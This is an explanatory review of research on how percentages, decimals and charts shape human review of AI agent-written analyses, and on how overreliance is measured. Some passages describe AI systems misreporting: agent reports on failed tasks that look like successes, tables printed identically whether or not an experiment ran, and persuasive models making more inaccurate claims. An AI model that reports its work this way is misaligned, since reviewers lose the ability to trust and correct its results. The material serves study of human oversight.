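# How numbers, charts and apparent rigor affect human review of AI-generated analyses

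## Reviewing an analysis that an AI agent wrote

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running experiments and analyzing data, and then reports the result. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept that report, such as a research lead or the colleague who asked for the analysis. Much of what the reviewer sees is quantitative, and it often looks like finished research, with percentages, tables, charts and significance tests. Psychologists and computer scientists have long studied how people respond to numbers and to advice from machines. Both subjects are relevant to agent-written analyses, which present a machine's advice as numbers. One practical worry is that reviewers may believe a report more, and check it less, because it looks rigorous.

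### What the reviewer sees

An agent might report that a change to a model raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8% on 400 test items, add "p = 0.03", and draw a bar chart of the two accuracy figures. Accuracy is the share of test items the model got right. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no real effect. A longer report expands on this with a headline metric, a table that breaks it down, some charts, and a description of the method, covering the data, the change and the comparison.

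An AI agent's report is based on code, logs (the running record of what the programs did) and result files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues point out in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) that the people who read the report often never see these, although decisions about what to fund, adopt or publish depend on its numbers. A reviewer can ask the agent where a figure came from, but the answer comes from the same source as the report, so someone would still have to open the files to confirm it.

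The unread material matters because very different work can produce the same headline figure. The same table might come from a single planned experiment or from the best of twenty attempts. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) lists what a written paper can leave out: how carefully the authors tuned the baseline (the older method used for comparison), which random seeds they chose (the starting numbers that fix the chance elements of a run), how they prepared the data, and which runs failed.

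Chen is writing about papers by human authors, and argues from the way peer review works rather than from measurements of it, but the point about effort also applies to analyses written by AI agents. To check a computational result properly, a reviewer has to rebuild the software environment, run the code and often debug it, and reviewers rarely have the time. An agent that writes reports faster does not reduce the time and effort needed to verify each one.

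### How common such reports are

The best current figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), which covers tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. According to a news article, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers also changed what they delegated, so better models and better choices of task could both explain the rise.

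The other 54% of tasks, which failed or needed help, matter as much to a reviewer, because an agent's report on a failed task may look the same as its report on a successful one. A reviewer also can't infer much about a given job from the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts a 79% success rate for monitoring models in training with a 75% failure rate on complex code for running finished models.

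Agents also do a large volume of work. The Rundown AI gives OpenAI's October average as 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. That figure measures running time, not the number of reports, and much of the time goes into code, but some goes into analysis. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), sorts the agents' work into phases that include analyzing experiments and communicating findings, and finds growth in every category. It adds that people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue".

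People outside the laboratories also delegate work on this scale. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) covered a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 80.6% had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than half an hour. The figure is rough because a model estimated the times and the sample included only users who let OpenAI train on their queries.

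### Trust, reliance, deference and overreliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people about it, while reliance means acting on an AI's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, distinguish the two because a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give some ordinary reasons for relying on AI, such as saving time and reducing workload. For example, a reviewer with a deadline might doubt an agent's table but paste it into the slides anyway. She would report low trust on a questionnaire, even though she relied on the table completely. An experiment in which charts raise people's ratings of trust therefore doesn't show that charts change what people do.

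Deference is accepting a claim because of who or what presents it, or how it is presented, without assessing its support. Overreliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include handing a task to an AI when one should not. Deference and overreliance often occur together. In Ibrahim and colleagues' example, a programmer defers to an AI and accepts its code, which has security holes, despite having the expertise to act differently.

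Deference and overreliance can occur separately. A reviewer who accepts a report without checking it has deferred, but has overrelied only if the report is wrong. Reviewers can also overrely without deferring, for example by spending an afternoon in the logs, missing the bug and approving the report. Deference is sometimes reasonable, since someone who has audited fifty of an agent's reports and found them sound has some reason to skip auditing the fifty-first. Because overreliance can happen with or without deference, a count of bad reports accepted cannot by itself explain why reviewers accepted them. An experimenter also has to know what the reviewers looked at.

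### How experiments measure reliance

Most of the experiments share a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, sets out its three stages: a person makes a first judgment, sees the AI's advice, and makes a final judgment. When the judgments are numbers, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

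Suppose a reviewer expects a change to improve accuracy by 1 percentage point. The agent reports 3.5 points, and the reviewer settles on 2. The weight of advice is (2 − 1) / (3.5 − 1) = 0.4, so the reviewer moved 40% of the way toward the agent's figure. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the advice and 1 if the reviewer adopts it completely. It is undefined if the advice equals the reviewer's first estimate.

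*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, found an average weight of advice of 0.38 for an "enterprise" AI, one that a company provides. Final forecasts were also more accurate on average than first ones. A high weight of advice is therefore not a fault in itself. It measures how far people moved toward the advice, and whether they should have moved depends on how good the advice was.

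Often the reviewer can only accept or reject each output. The overreliance rate is then the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Say an agent makes 100 claims, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the reviewer accepts 12 of the wrong claims and rejects 4 of the right ones. The overreliance rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the underreliance rate is 4/80, or 5%.

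Neither rate means much alone. For example, a reviewer can eliminate overreliance by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test must score reviewers on both catching AI errors and leaving correct output alone.

Researchers have not agreed on how much acceptance is too much, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) describes competing standards. Under one, people rely too much on an AI when they accept its suggestions more often than it is right. The reviewer above fails this standard by accepting 88 of 100 claims from an agent that got 80 of them right. Under another, people rely too much only when they accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. The same reviewer meets this standard, having accepted 60% of the wrong claims and 95% of the right ones.

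The choice of denominator can matter even more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts overreliance only when people who were right at first switch to wrong advice. This happened in 1.7% of the cases in which the humans started out correct. The 60% above is a share of the AI's errors instead, so the two figures don't show that the teams were thirty-five times more careful.

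Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that common ways of judging reliance on AI can lead to conflicting conclusions. In many experiments, a person working with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers count errors in the usual way, most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. Guo and colleagues propose defining reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and comparing it with the rate for an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They then distinguish between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom ("reliance loss") and the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions ("discrimination loss").

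Suppose a reviewer and an agent disagree on ten cases, and the agent is right in seven and the reviewer in three. A reviewer who can tell when the agent is right follows it in those seven cases and gets all ten right. A reviewer who follows the agent in seven cases picked at random gets 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8 right on average, fewer than the seven they would get by always following it. Both reviewers rely on the agent equally often, so the 4.2-case difference between them is entirely discrimination loss.

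The apparent rigor of charts and decimals could lead reviewers to accept more reports, both good and bad. It could also make good reports harder to tell from bad ones without changing the overall acceptance rate. An experiment that recorded only that rate would miss the second effect.

None of these measures was designed for agents' reports. Weight of advice and Guo and colleagues' definition both require a judgment that the person formed before seeing the AI's. Someone who opens an agent's report may have no such judgment, because the agent's figure is the first one they see. Also, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, whereas the reviewer of a technical analysis may well be a specialist.

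### Why numbers deserve some trust

Some of the extra weight that people give to numbers is sensible rather than biased. If an analysis says "the change raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8%", a reader can compare that with the result of a rival method, and someone with the result files can recompute it. The claim can also be shown to be false, whereas "the change helped noticeably" is vague enough to fit almost any result.

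Researchers have built tools that check whether the numbers in a paper are consistent. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics reported with them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount that its developers ran it on about a quarter of a million p-values from psychology and found at least one inconsistency in around half of the papers they examined. The GRIM test looks for averages that are impossible given the sample size. For example, if twenty people each give a whole-number rating, the mean has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 cannot be right. No program could check a purely verbal description this way. Still, the inconsistencies that statcheck found had been in print until somebody recomputed the numbers, which shows that checkable numbers can go unchecked.

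According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. An argument too vague to include signs could not have contained this error.

Statcheck and GRIM can only detect printed numbers that disagree with one another or with the sample size, not confirm that a particular experiment produced them. A reviewer who wants to confirm that needs each number's provenance, the record of which run, data and code it came from. Readers of conventional papers seldom get the raw output of a run, but agents often save it in files, so a reviewer can in principle check where the numbers came from, though doing so takes time.

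The case for trusting numbers therefore depends on how likely someone is to check them. Agents' reports often contain errors and reviewers often check little, so a check may be unlikely. An agent can print 74.8% in the same table, to the same decimal place, whether it ran a sound experiment or none at all. Experimenters can test whether people trust a report more because of its form, beyond what its evidence justifies, by giving one group a fact in words and another group the same fact in figures, with the same evidence behind both.

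## Why quantified claims outweigh unquantified ones

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, on choices between two options. Participants saw the same facts in different formats and tended to pick whichever option was better on the attribute shown as a number. Chang and colleagues call this tendency quantification fixation. It appeared in 20 of the experiments, and the remaining one tested a possible explanation for it.

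### Choosing a hotel and promoting an engineer

In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a room for a vacation. Hotel Luxe had five stars and cost $400 a night, while Hotel Milton had three stars and cost $100. One group saw the ratings as numerals (5.0 and 3.0) and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other saw the prices as numerals and the ratings as rows of stars. Both groups knew prices on the site ran from $100 to $500, so they could work out that each cash symbol stood for about $100.

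Hotel Luxe was chosen by 51.6% of the people who saw ratings as numerals and 33.0% of those who saw prices as numerals. The gap between these percentages, measured by Cohen's h, was 0.38. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. According to the *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*, the online experiments produced values from 0.245 to 0.815.

The hotel result doesn't show what people would have chosen without the mixture of formats. Chang and colleagues tested this by asking 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote. The first engineer had a 95% chance of advancing and a 70% chance of staying at the company. The second had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants read phrases instead of percentages, such as "almost certain" for 95%, along with a key that gave the percentage for each phrase.

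| Format of the two attributes | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both as numbers | 27.9% |
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Only advancement as a number | 44.2% |
| Only retention as a number | 21.8% |

The first two groups did not differ significantly. Numbers changed people's choices only when one attribute had them and the other did not.

The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In another experiment, participants hired a real worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker had answered correctly. They saw the candidates' scores on two other games, one as a numeral and one as a bar. Participants chose the candidate with the better math score 66.5% of the time when math was shown as a numeral and 54.5% of the time when it was shown as a bar. Math predicted trivia performance better than the other game did, so favoring the numeral helped participants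 who saw math as a numeral. Those who saw math as a bar earned 6% less because their numeral showed the less informative score.

A reviewer often has to accept or reject a single report rather than choose between two. The *Supplementary Materials* include a similar version of the hotel experiment, in which people saw one hotel and decided whether to book it. For Hotel Luxe, 72.4% said yes when its rating was given as a numeral, compared with 40.2% when its price was given as a numeral. The format made no significant difference for Hotel Milton.

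Format can also affect how people value a single uncertain prospect. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) found that people set lower reservation prices (the limit at which they would still trade) when they read medium and high likelihoods in words rather than numbers. This held after adjusting for people who took the words to mean a different probability.

### Comparison fluency

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easily people can judge differences and how easy the judging feels. A reader can subtract 80 from 95 directly, but has to turn "very good chance" and "almost certain" into numbers before finding the difference between them. People give more weight to the attribute whose differences are easier to judge, even though it may not be the more important one. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision Making*, Katy Milkman,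 one of the researchers, warns against picking a recipe rated 4.8 over one rated 4.7 without thinking about the ingredients.

If quantification fixation depends on numbers being easy to compare, awkward numbers should weaken it. In one test, people chose between two public projects, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some saw scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy scores, 84.1% chose the higher-benefit project when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the numeric attribute had lost its advantage. A second experiment with different scores found a smaller change, with awkward fractions reducing the effect from about 34 percentage points to 25. Ease of comparison therefore explains some of quantification fixation,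 but how much is unclear.

The effect was also stronger among people who feel comfortable with numbers. Chang and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 602 US adults which of two charities should receive a real dollar. They also measured how comfortable participants said they were with numbers (subjective numeracy) and how well they answered four numerical questions (objective numeracy). The effect was about 10 percentage points larger for each extra point on the six-point comfort scale. Scores on the numerical questions made no detectable difference, which counts against poor mathematical skill as the cause. The results fit the idea that people rely on numbers because numbers feel easy to use. Technical reviewers are presumably more comfortable with numbers than most people, so their skill may not protect them.

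The researchers also tested several rival explanations. People did not rate an attribute as more important when it was given as a number. They remembered numerals only slightly better than icons (93.3% correct against 91.7%), and this difference did not predict their choices. Price ranges such as $25 to $45 shifted choices as much as single prices did, so the effect does not depend on exact figures, although extra digits may influence readers in other ways. The experiments show that people give numbers more weight in decisions, but Chang and colleagues leave open whether people also find numbers more trustworthy.

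People gave numerals more weight than bar charts, even though a bar can show a score just as finely. In a choice between two used cars, 62.8% of people chose the car in better condition when its condition score was a numeral and its safety score a bar. Only 23.6% chose it when the formats were swapped. This was the largest effect in the online experiments. In a further test with the public projects, the researchers added tick marks to the bars and made people wait ten seconds before choosing, and still found a gap of 27.6 percentage points. They also asked some people to compare the difference between two bars with the difference between two numerals. Most (77.6%) correctly judged the differences to be equal, but asking the question did not reduce the effect, so people can apparently read a bar correctly and still give it less weight.

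### Managers and auditors

Participants in these experiments had little reason to suspect the numbers, but a manager reading a proposal may have plenty, because its preparer often wants it approved. Kadous, Koonce and Towry (2005), in *Quantification and Persuasion in Managerial Judgement*, proposed that a good quantified analysis makes the preparer look more competent and the promised outcome more plausible, but also gives the manager details to criticize.

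Knowledge@Wharton's *It's All in the Numbers. Or Is It?*, a 2003 article about an earlier version of the research, describes how Kadous and colleagues tested this. MBA students with work experience decided whether a company should postpone expensive maintenance and explained their decisions, which let the researchers see how closely they had examined the figures. The researchers varied how subjective the data were and what the preparer stood to gain. In one version, the preparer was about to leave the position and would benefit from higher short-term profits. When the preparer's interests conflicted with the company's, numbers were unlikely to help the proposal unless readers believed the data were objective. Towry says numbers built on guesswork can leave a proposal worse off than no numbers would.

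Experienced auditors seem less swayed by numbers in some respects. Anderson, Kadous and Koonce (2004), in *The role of incentives to manage earnings and quantification in auditors' evaluations*, asked 113 of them to judge management's explanation for an unexpected change in revenue. The managers' incentives affected how persuasive the auditors found the explanation, but quantifying it did not. This is evidence against a general tendency to believe claims because they include figures.

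But auditors who ignored the numbers could miss an inadequate explanation. If revenue rose by $5 million and management credits a new customer who spent $1 million, most of the increase is still unexplained. Anderson and colleagues found that auditors failed to use this kind of information when they saw little reason for managers to distort the accounts.

A later study examined audits of fair value, an estimate of what an asset would sell for that often depends on assumptions management chooses, such as future growth. Joe, Vandervelde and Wu (2017), in *Use of high quantification evidence in fair value audits*, found that auditors planned to spend a smaller share of their effort testing these subjective inputs when the client was risky and its evidence was highly quantified. The tendency persisted even when a regulator's alert reminded them to concentrate on the inputs most open to bias.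 The auditors did increase their total effort, so measuring only hours of checking would not have revealed the problem.

The two audit results are compatible, because Anderson and colleagues measured how convincing an explanation was and Joe and colleagues measured what auditors planned to check. Numbers could leave a reviewer's opinion of a report unchanged and still draw attention away from its weakest assumptions. Joe and colleagues warn that managers could use quantified evidence as a distraction.

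### The number of claims

An agent's report may contain dozens of claims, and having so many could persuade a reader regardless of their form. The best evidence comes from conversations in which an AI tries to change someone's mind, mostly about politics. The researchers counted every fact-checkable statement, with or without a number.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking to a language model. Each model followed one of eight persuasive strategies, chosen at random. An instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about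 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions.

Models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. When the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive.

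The 2025 experiments varied the instructions rather than directly varying the number of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test by limiting what an AI could write. The AI competed against elite competitive debaters, whom the researchers had coached using the AI that had previously beaten them. Without limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and moved opinion 4.1 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

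This limit reduced length, speed and claims together, so the comparison cannot show that claims alone were responsible. Other results from the same study suggest that the number of claims mattered. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also poor at noticing errors, as their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The effect of coaching fits less well, because it led the debaters to make 54% more claims, from a low starting point, without making them significantly more persuasive.

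Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a form of deference. Alternatively, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that the person finds convincing. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations. Most of the effect faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this may not help a reviewer who approves a report soon after reading it.

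### When accuracy has a number and leakage does not

None of these studies tested how people review an AI agent's analysis, so applying their results to one is an inference. In the earlier example, accuracy rose from 71.3% for the old model to 74.8% for the new one. Suppose the agent adds that "some test items may also appear in the training data". Such overlap is a form of data leakage, and it can let the model score well by remembering answers. The reviewer can see the 3.5-point gain but has no comparable figure for the leakage. If quantification fixation carries over, the reviewer will give the gain too much weight and the leakage too little.

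A changed test set creates a similar problem. The agent might mention that it replaced some faulty items between the two runs. The scores then come from different tests, so the difference between them may be poor evidence of how the models compare, but reviewers can still calculate it just as easily.

Hotel guests can reasonably accept a higher price for a better rating because the two are separate attributes. Leakage, however, can make the accuracy figure itself meaningless. A reviewer who weighs leakage against a 3.5-point gain has therefore misunderstood the problem, even if they give the leakage considerable weight.

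The effect may not carry over to reviews of AI-generated analyses. Most of Chang and colleagues' participants were members of the public doing a two- or three-minute task. A specialist may know that leakage can invalidate a result and stop reading as soon as it is mentioned. The MBA students' reactions suggest that suspicion of the preparer also weakens the appeal of numbers. However, reviewers may be less suspicious of an AI agent, which has no bonus or promotion at stake, and Joe and colleagues found their effect among professionals, even after an explicit warning.

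If the inference is right, giving the caveat a number should help, because people in the promotion experiment chose similarly when both attributes had the same format. Suppose 60 of the 400 test items also appear in the training data. The new model got 299 of the 400 right and the old model 285, a gain of 3.5 points. On the 340 items that do not overlap, they got 242 and 241 right, a gain of 0.3 points. Sometimes an agent cannot count the overlap, for example because it lacks access to the training data. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises people who cannot quantify something to stress its magnitude instead. Here the agent could write that the overlap may be large enough to explain the entire gain.

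## False precision and what extra digits signal

### How many digits 400 test items support

The new model's accuracy of 74.8% is correct for the 400 test items in the running example. Reviewers usually want to know something more general, such as how often the model would be right on other questions of the same kind. The 400 items are only a sample of those questions, and another 400 would have given a somewhat different score.

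The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to another. For a proportion p measured on n items, the formula is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error here is √(0.748 × 0.252 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the old model's 71.3% has a standard error of about the same size. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so the new model's true accuracy could plausibly be between 70.5% and 79.1%. The digit after the decimal point carries almost no information about the true accuracy. The agent would need about 190,000 test items to shrink the standard error to a tenth of a point. Testing whether the 3.5-point gap between the two models could be chance requires a separate calculation, because both models answered the same items.

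Presenting 74.8% as the model's general accuracy is therefore false precision, which means stating a number more precisely than the evidence allows. The figure still follows the usual rules of thumb. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) notes that several publication guidelines recommend two or three significant digits, and 74.8% has three.

Sometimes the data do support a decimal place. In *Trenger vi alle desimalene?* ("Do we need all the decimals?"), a note in a Norwegian medical journal, Lydersen and Skovlund defend using one for the average height of 499 boys aged 18, which was 180.1 cm. The heights had a standard deviation of 7.0 cm, so the average has a standard error of only about 0.3 cm and a 95% confidence interval from 179.5 to 180.7 cm. A change of one in the last digit of the height is about a third of a standard error, compared with less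 than a twentieth for the accuracy figure.

The decimal in 74.8% does have one good use. A reader who knows there were 400 items can work out that the model got exactly 299 right, whereas "75%" could also mean 300 or 301. This helps with consistency checks such as the GRIM test. Writing "299 of 400" would be better, since it gives the count directly and shows the sample size.

### Mental scales and conversational norms

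When people estimate a quantity just after seeing a number, called an anchor, their estimates tend to stay close to it. Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, found in five studies that estimates stay closer to a precise anchor than to a round one. They suggest that people adjust from the anchor in steps, and that they take smaller steps from a precise anchor because they are using a finer mental scale. A reviewer who doubts a score of "75%" might step down to 70%, while one who doubts "74.8%" might step down to 74.5% or 74%.

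The other main explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives as much detail as they need, and only detail the speaker can vouch for. If someone reports a marathon winner's time as 2 hours, 48 minutes and 2.92 seconds, the listener looks for a reason why the speaker included fractions of a second. In a pilot study reported in *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013), 82% of 45 people thought this version was more likely than "2 hours 48 minutes" to mean that the runner-up had finished close behind.

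If precise numbers influence people by creating a finer mental scale, they should do so regardless of who supplies them or what the question is. If they work through conversational norms, the extra digits should lose their influence when they are irrelevant to the question or when no cooperative speaker chose them.

Zhang and Schwarz used basketball statistics to test whether an anchor's relevance to an estimate matters. They told students that LeBron James, fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, had made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The students then guessed the percentage for another player. For the player ranked eighth, the average guess was 41.0% after the round figure and 47.3% after the precise one. For the player ranked 108th, the decimal made no significant difference, but James's figure still influenced the guesses. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw it in either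 form guessed about 33%, while people who saw no figure guessed 42%.

The basketball result favors the conversational-norms explanation, although both processes may operate. The mental-scale explanation also depends on people adjusting away from an anchor in one direction, and a later paper, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reports no evidence that they do.

If extra digits influence reviewers most in close comparisons, a reviewer might take the decimal in 74.8% most seriously when comparing the new model with a rival that scored 74.1%. But the decimal is least useful there, because the 0.7-point gap is well below the 2.2-point standard error for a 400-item test.

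### What digits reveal about the person who wrote them

People tend to round when they are unsure, so it is reasonable for listeners to treat precision as a sign of knowledge. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) showed 40 people a list of 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number that did not end in zero. After a short break, participants answered questions about 20 of the facts and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers scored the precision of each answer by counting the zeros at the end.

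Participants gave rounded answers about half the time, although no correct answer was round. Their more precise answers tended to be more accurate, but the average correlation was weak, at 0.22. Precision correlated more strongly with stated confidence, at 0.42. Among people who varied their rounding, precision still had an average correlation of 0.18 with accuracy after the researchers controlled for confidence, so it held some information that the confidence ratings lacked.

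Seven of the 40 participants never rounded. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for the others, and they were slightly less confident. Better memory therefore seems unlikely to explain their exact answers. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but Welsh and colleagues had seen similar groups in their pilot studies. They suggest that such people fill in meaningless final digits when they don't know the answer.

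People can also add digits on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues recount that a survey team measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded.

An AI agent's tables resemble the answers of the seven people who never rounded. A program often prints every figure in a column to the same number of decimal places, regardless of the evidence for each. It might show "75.0%" for both a test of 40 items and a test of 40,000, though the standard errors are 6.8 points and 0.2 points. Readers who have learned from conversation that people round when they are unsure won't find that signal in the table.

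### Advice with more digits

People appear to use precision to decide whom to listen to. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments on this that Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer ran in 2014. In one, volunteers read other people's answers to geography questions and judged how confident each person had been. They rated people who gave answers like 20.85 miles as more confident than people who gave answers like 21 miles.

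In the other experiment, which resembled a television price-guessing game, audience members suggested either round prices such as $60 or precise ones such as $63. When participants chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who had given precise prices, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. Oppenheimer cautions, citing research on legal testimony, that people may become more skeptical of someone who was confident and turned out to be wrong. That skepticism depends on discovering the mistake, which a reviewer who never opens the result files may not do.

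*How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze and Loschelder, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment with 195 people on how much people follow advice, rather than which adviser they choose. It tested two predictions, that people would follow advice more as it became more precise and that very precise advice would seem excessive and lose influence. The results supported a weak form of the first prediction, since advice taking generally rose with precision, but not at every step.

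Participants also followed advice more when they rated its quality higher, and these ratings statistically accounted for the effect of precision. Schultze and Loschelder did not manipulate perceived quality, so they could not show that it caused people to follow the advice more. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people who cannot judge a figure directly treat its precision as evidence of its quality, which would be a form of deference.

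### When precision puts experts off

Experienced negotiators respond to extra digits differently from amateurs. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments with 1,320 people. In the first, 223 real-estate agents and 230 people from other occupations studied the details of a house and stated the most they would pay for it. The asking price was always close to €980,000, but the researchers varied its precision from two digits (€980,000) to eight (for example, €978,781.63). Each additional digit raised the amateurs' maximum price by about €29,500 on average. The agents' maximum rose at first and then fell, with the fitted curve peaking at about five digits.

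In a later experiment, Loschelder and colleagues tested whether this difference came from knowing the product or how people negotiate. They compared car mechanics with car salespeople, two groups with similar time in the trade but very different selling experience. Both groups considered buying a used car for about €28,000.

| Seller's opening price | Most that mechanics would pay | Most that salespeople would pay |
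|---|---|---|
| Round (€28,000) | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| To the nearest €10 (such as €27,830) | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| To the cent (such as €27,837.63) | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| To the cent, with reasons | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The mechanics knew cars well but behaved like the amateurs in the house experiment. If the same holds for technical reviewers, knowing the subject of an analysis may protect them less than knowing how people in the field normally report such numbers.

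In all five experiments, the effect of precision tracked how competent the other party seemed. Amateurs took extra digits as a sign of competence, while experts saw too many digits as a sign of incompetence. The finer mental scale that Janiszewski and Uy proposed, which the researchers tested by measuring how precise people's counteroffers were, did not explain the results.

The salespeople's offers recovered when the seller gave reasons for the price. The seller claimed to have corrected an expert's valuation for inspections by licensed dealers, a small scratch, and the car's history of long-distance driving. None of these explains a price that ends in 63 cents, and the seller did not say how much any of them changed the price. The salespeople still offered about €2,400 more than they did for the same kind of price without reasons. A similar experiment with recruiters and salary requests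 found a difference in the same direction, but it was only marginally significant. Loschelder and colleagues leave open whether an unconvincing explanation would work equally well.

An agent's report nearly always includes reasons, because it describes the data and method alongside the results. Decimals are also normal in its field. Loschelder and colleagues expect experts to object less in markets where precise numbers are the norm, such as stock trading. A specialist who would distrust a used car priced to the cent may see nothing odd in an accuracy of 74.8%, or even 74.75%.

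Some readers may be suspicious of confidence more generally. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* compares people who score low and high on a test of cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an intuitive answer. Low scorers tended to take a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggested that certainty was reasonable. Certainty may well seem reasonable for a model's computed test score, since the arithmetic is certain even though the model's performance on other items is not.

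### Numbers that come from a machine

If readers respond to precision because they assume a speaker chose it, they might ignore that precision when a machine produced the number. Zhang and Schwarz tested this with 112 people online. Participants saw a retail price of either $30 or $29.75 for a DVD drive and estimated what retailers paid for it. Some read that a major retailer charged this price. Others chose three retailers from a list and saw a message while a computer program supposedly calculated the average price.

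When the price came from the retailer, people estimated the retailer's cost at $8.20 below the round price and only $4.70 below the precise one. When the price came from the program, they estimated the cost at $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, a difference well within chance.

In *When do you trust AI?*, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021) found across five studies that consumers rated AI recommendations more favorably, and were more willing to act on them, when the AI gave precise rather than imprecise figures. In three of the studies, trust statistically accounted for the effect. The size of the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the quality of the recommended product.

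Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Zhang and Schwarz changed the kind of number along with its source, since the retailer had set a price and the program had calculated an average. An average of three prices will often end in odd cents, so people would not infer much from $29.75. The experiment was also small, with about 28 people in each group, and could have missed a modest effect of precision in the program's number.

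The experiments also measured different responses. Zhang and Schwarz measured how far a number shifted people's estimates of something else toward it, while Kim and colleagues asked people how they felt about a recommendation and whether they would act on it. A reader could think better of a system that prints exact figures without moving their own estimates closer to those figures. For example, a reviewer might like an agent's report more because of its decimals, yet expect the same accuracy from the model as before.

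People may also treat a modern AI more like a speaker. The program in the 2013 experiment fetched prices and displayed an average. A recommendation system gives advice, and an AI agent also writes paragraphs, chooses which results to mention and answers questions about them. Readers may assume that such a system chose its decimals for a reason. Even readers who see it as a machine may take detailed output as evidence of a thorough calculation, without assuming anything about its intentions.

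Kim and colleagues' experiments are closer to the case of reviewing an agent's work because their participants received recommendations from an AI. But the participants were consumers, and accepting a product recommendation differs from approving a research result. An experimenter could test the effect of extra digits directly by giving reviewers agent-written reports that are identical except for the stated accuracy (75%, 74.8% or 74.75%), then recording what they conclude and which files they open.

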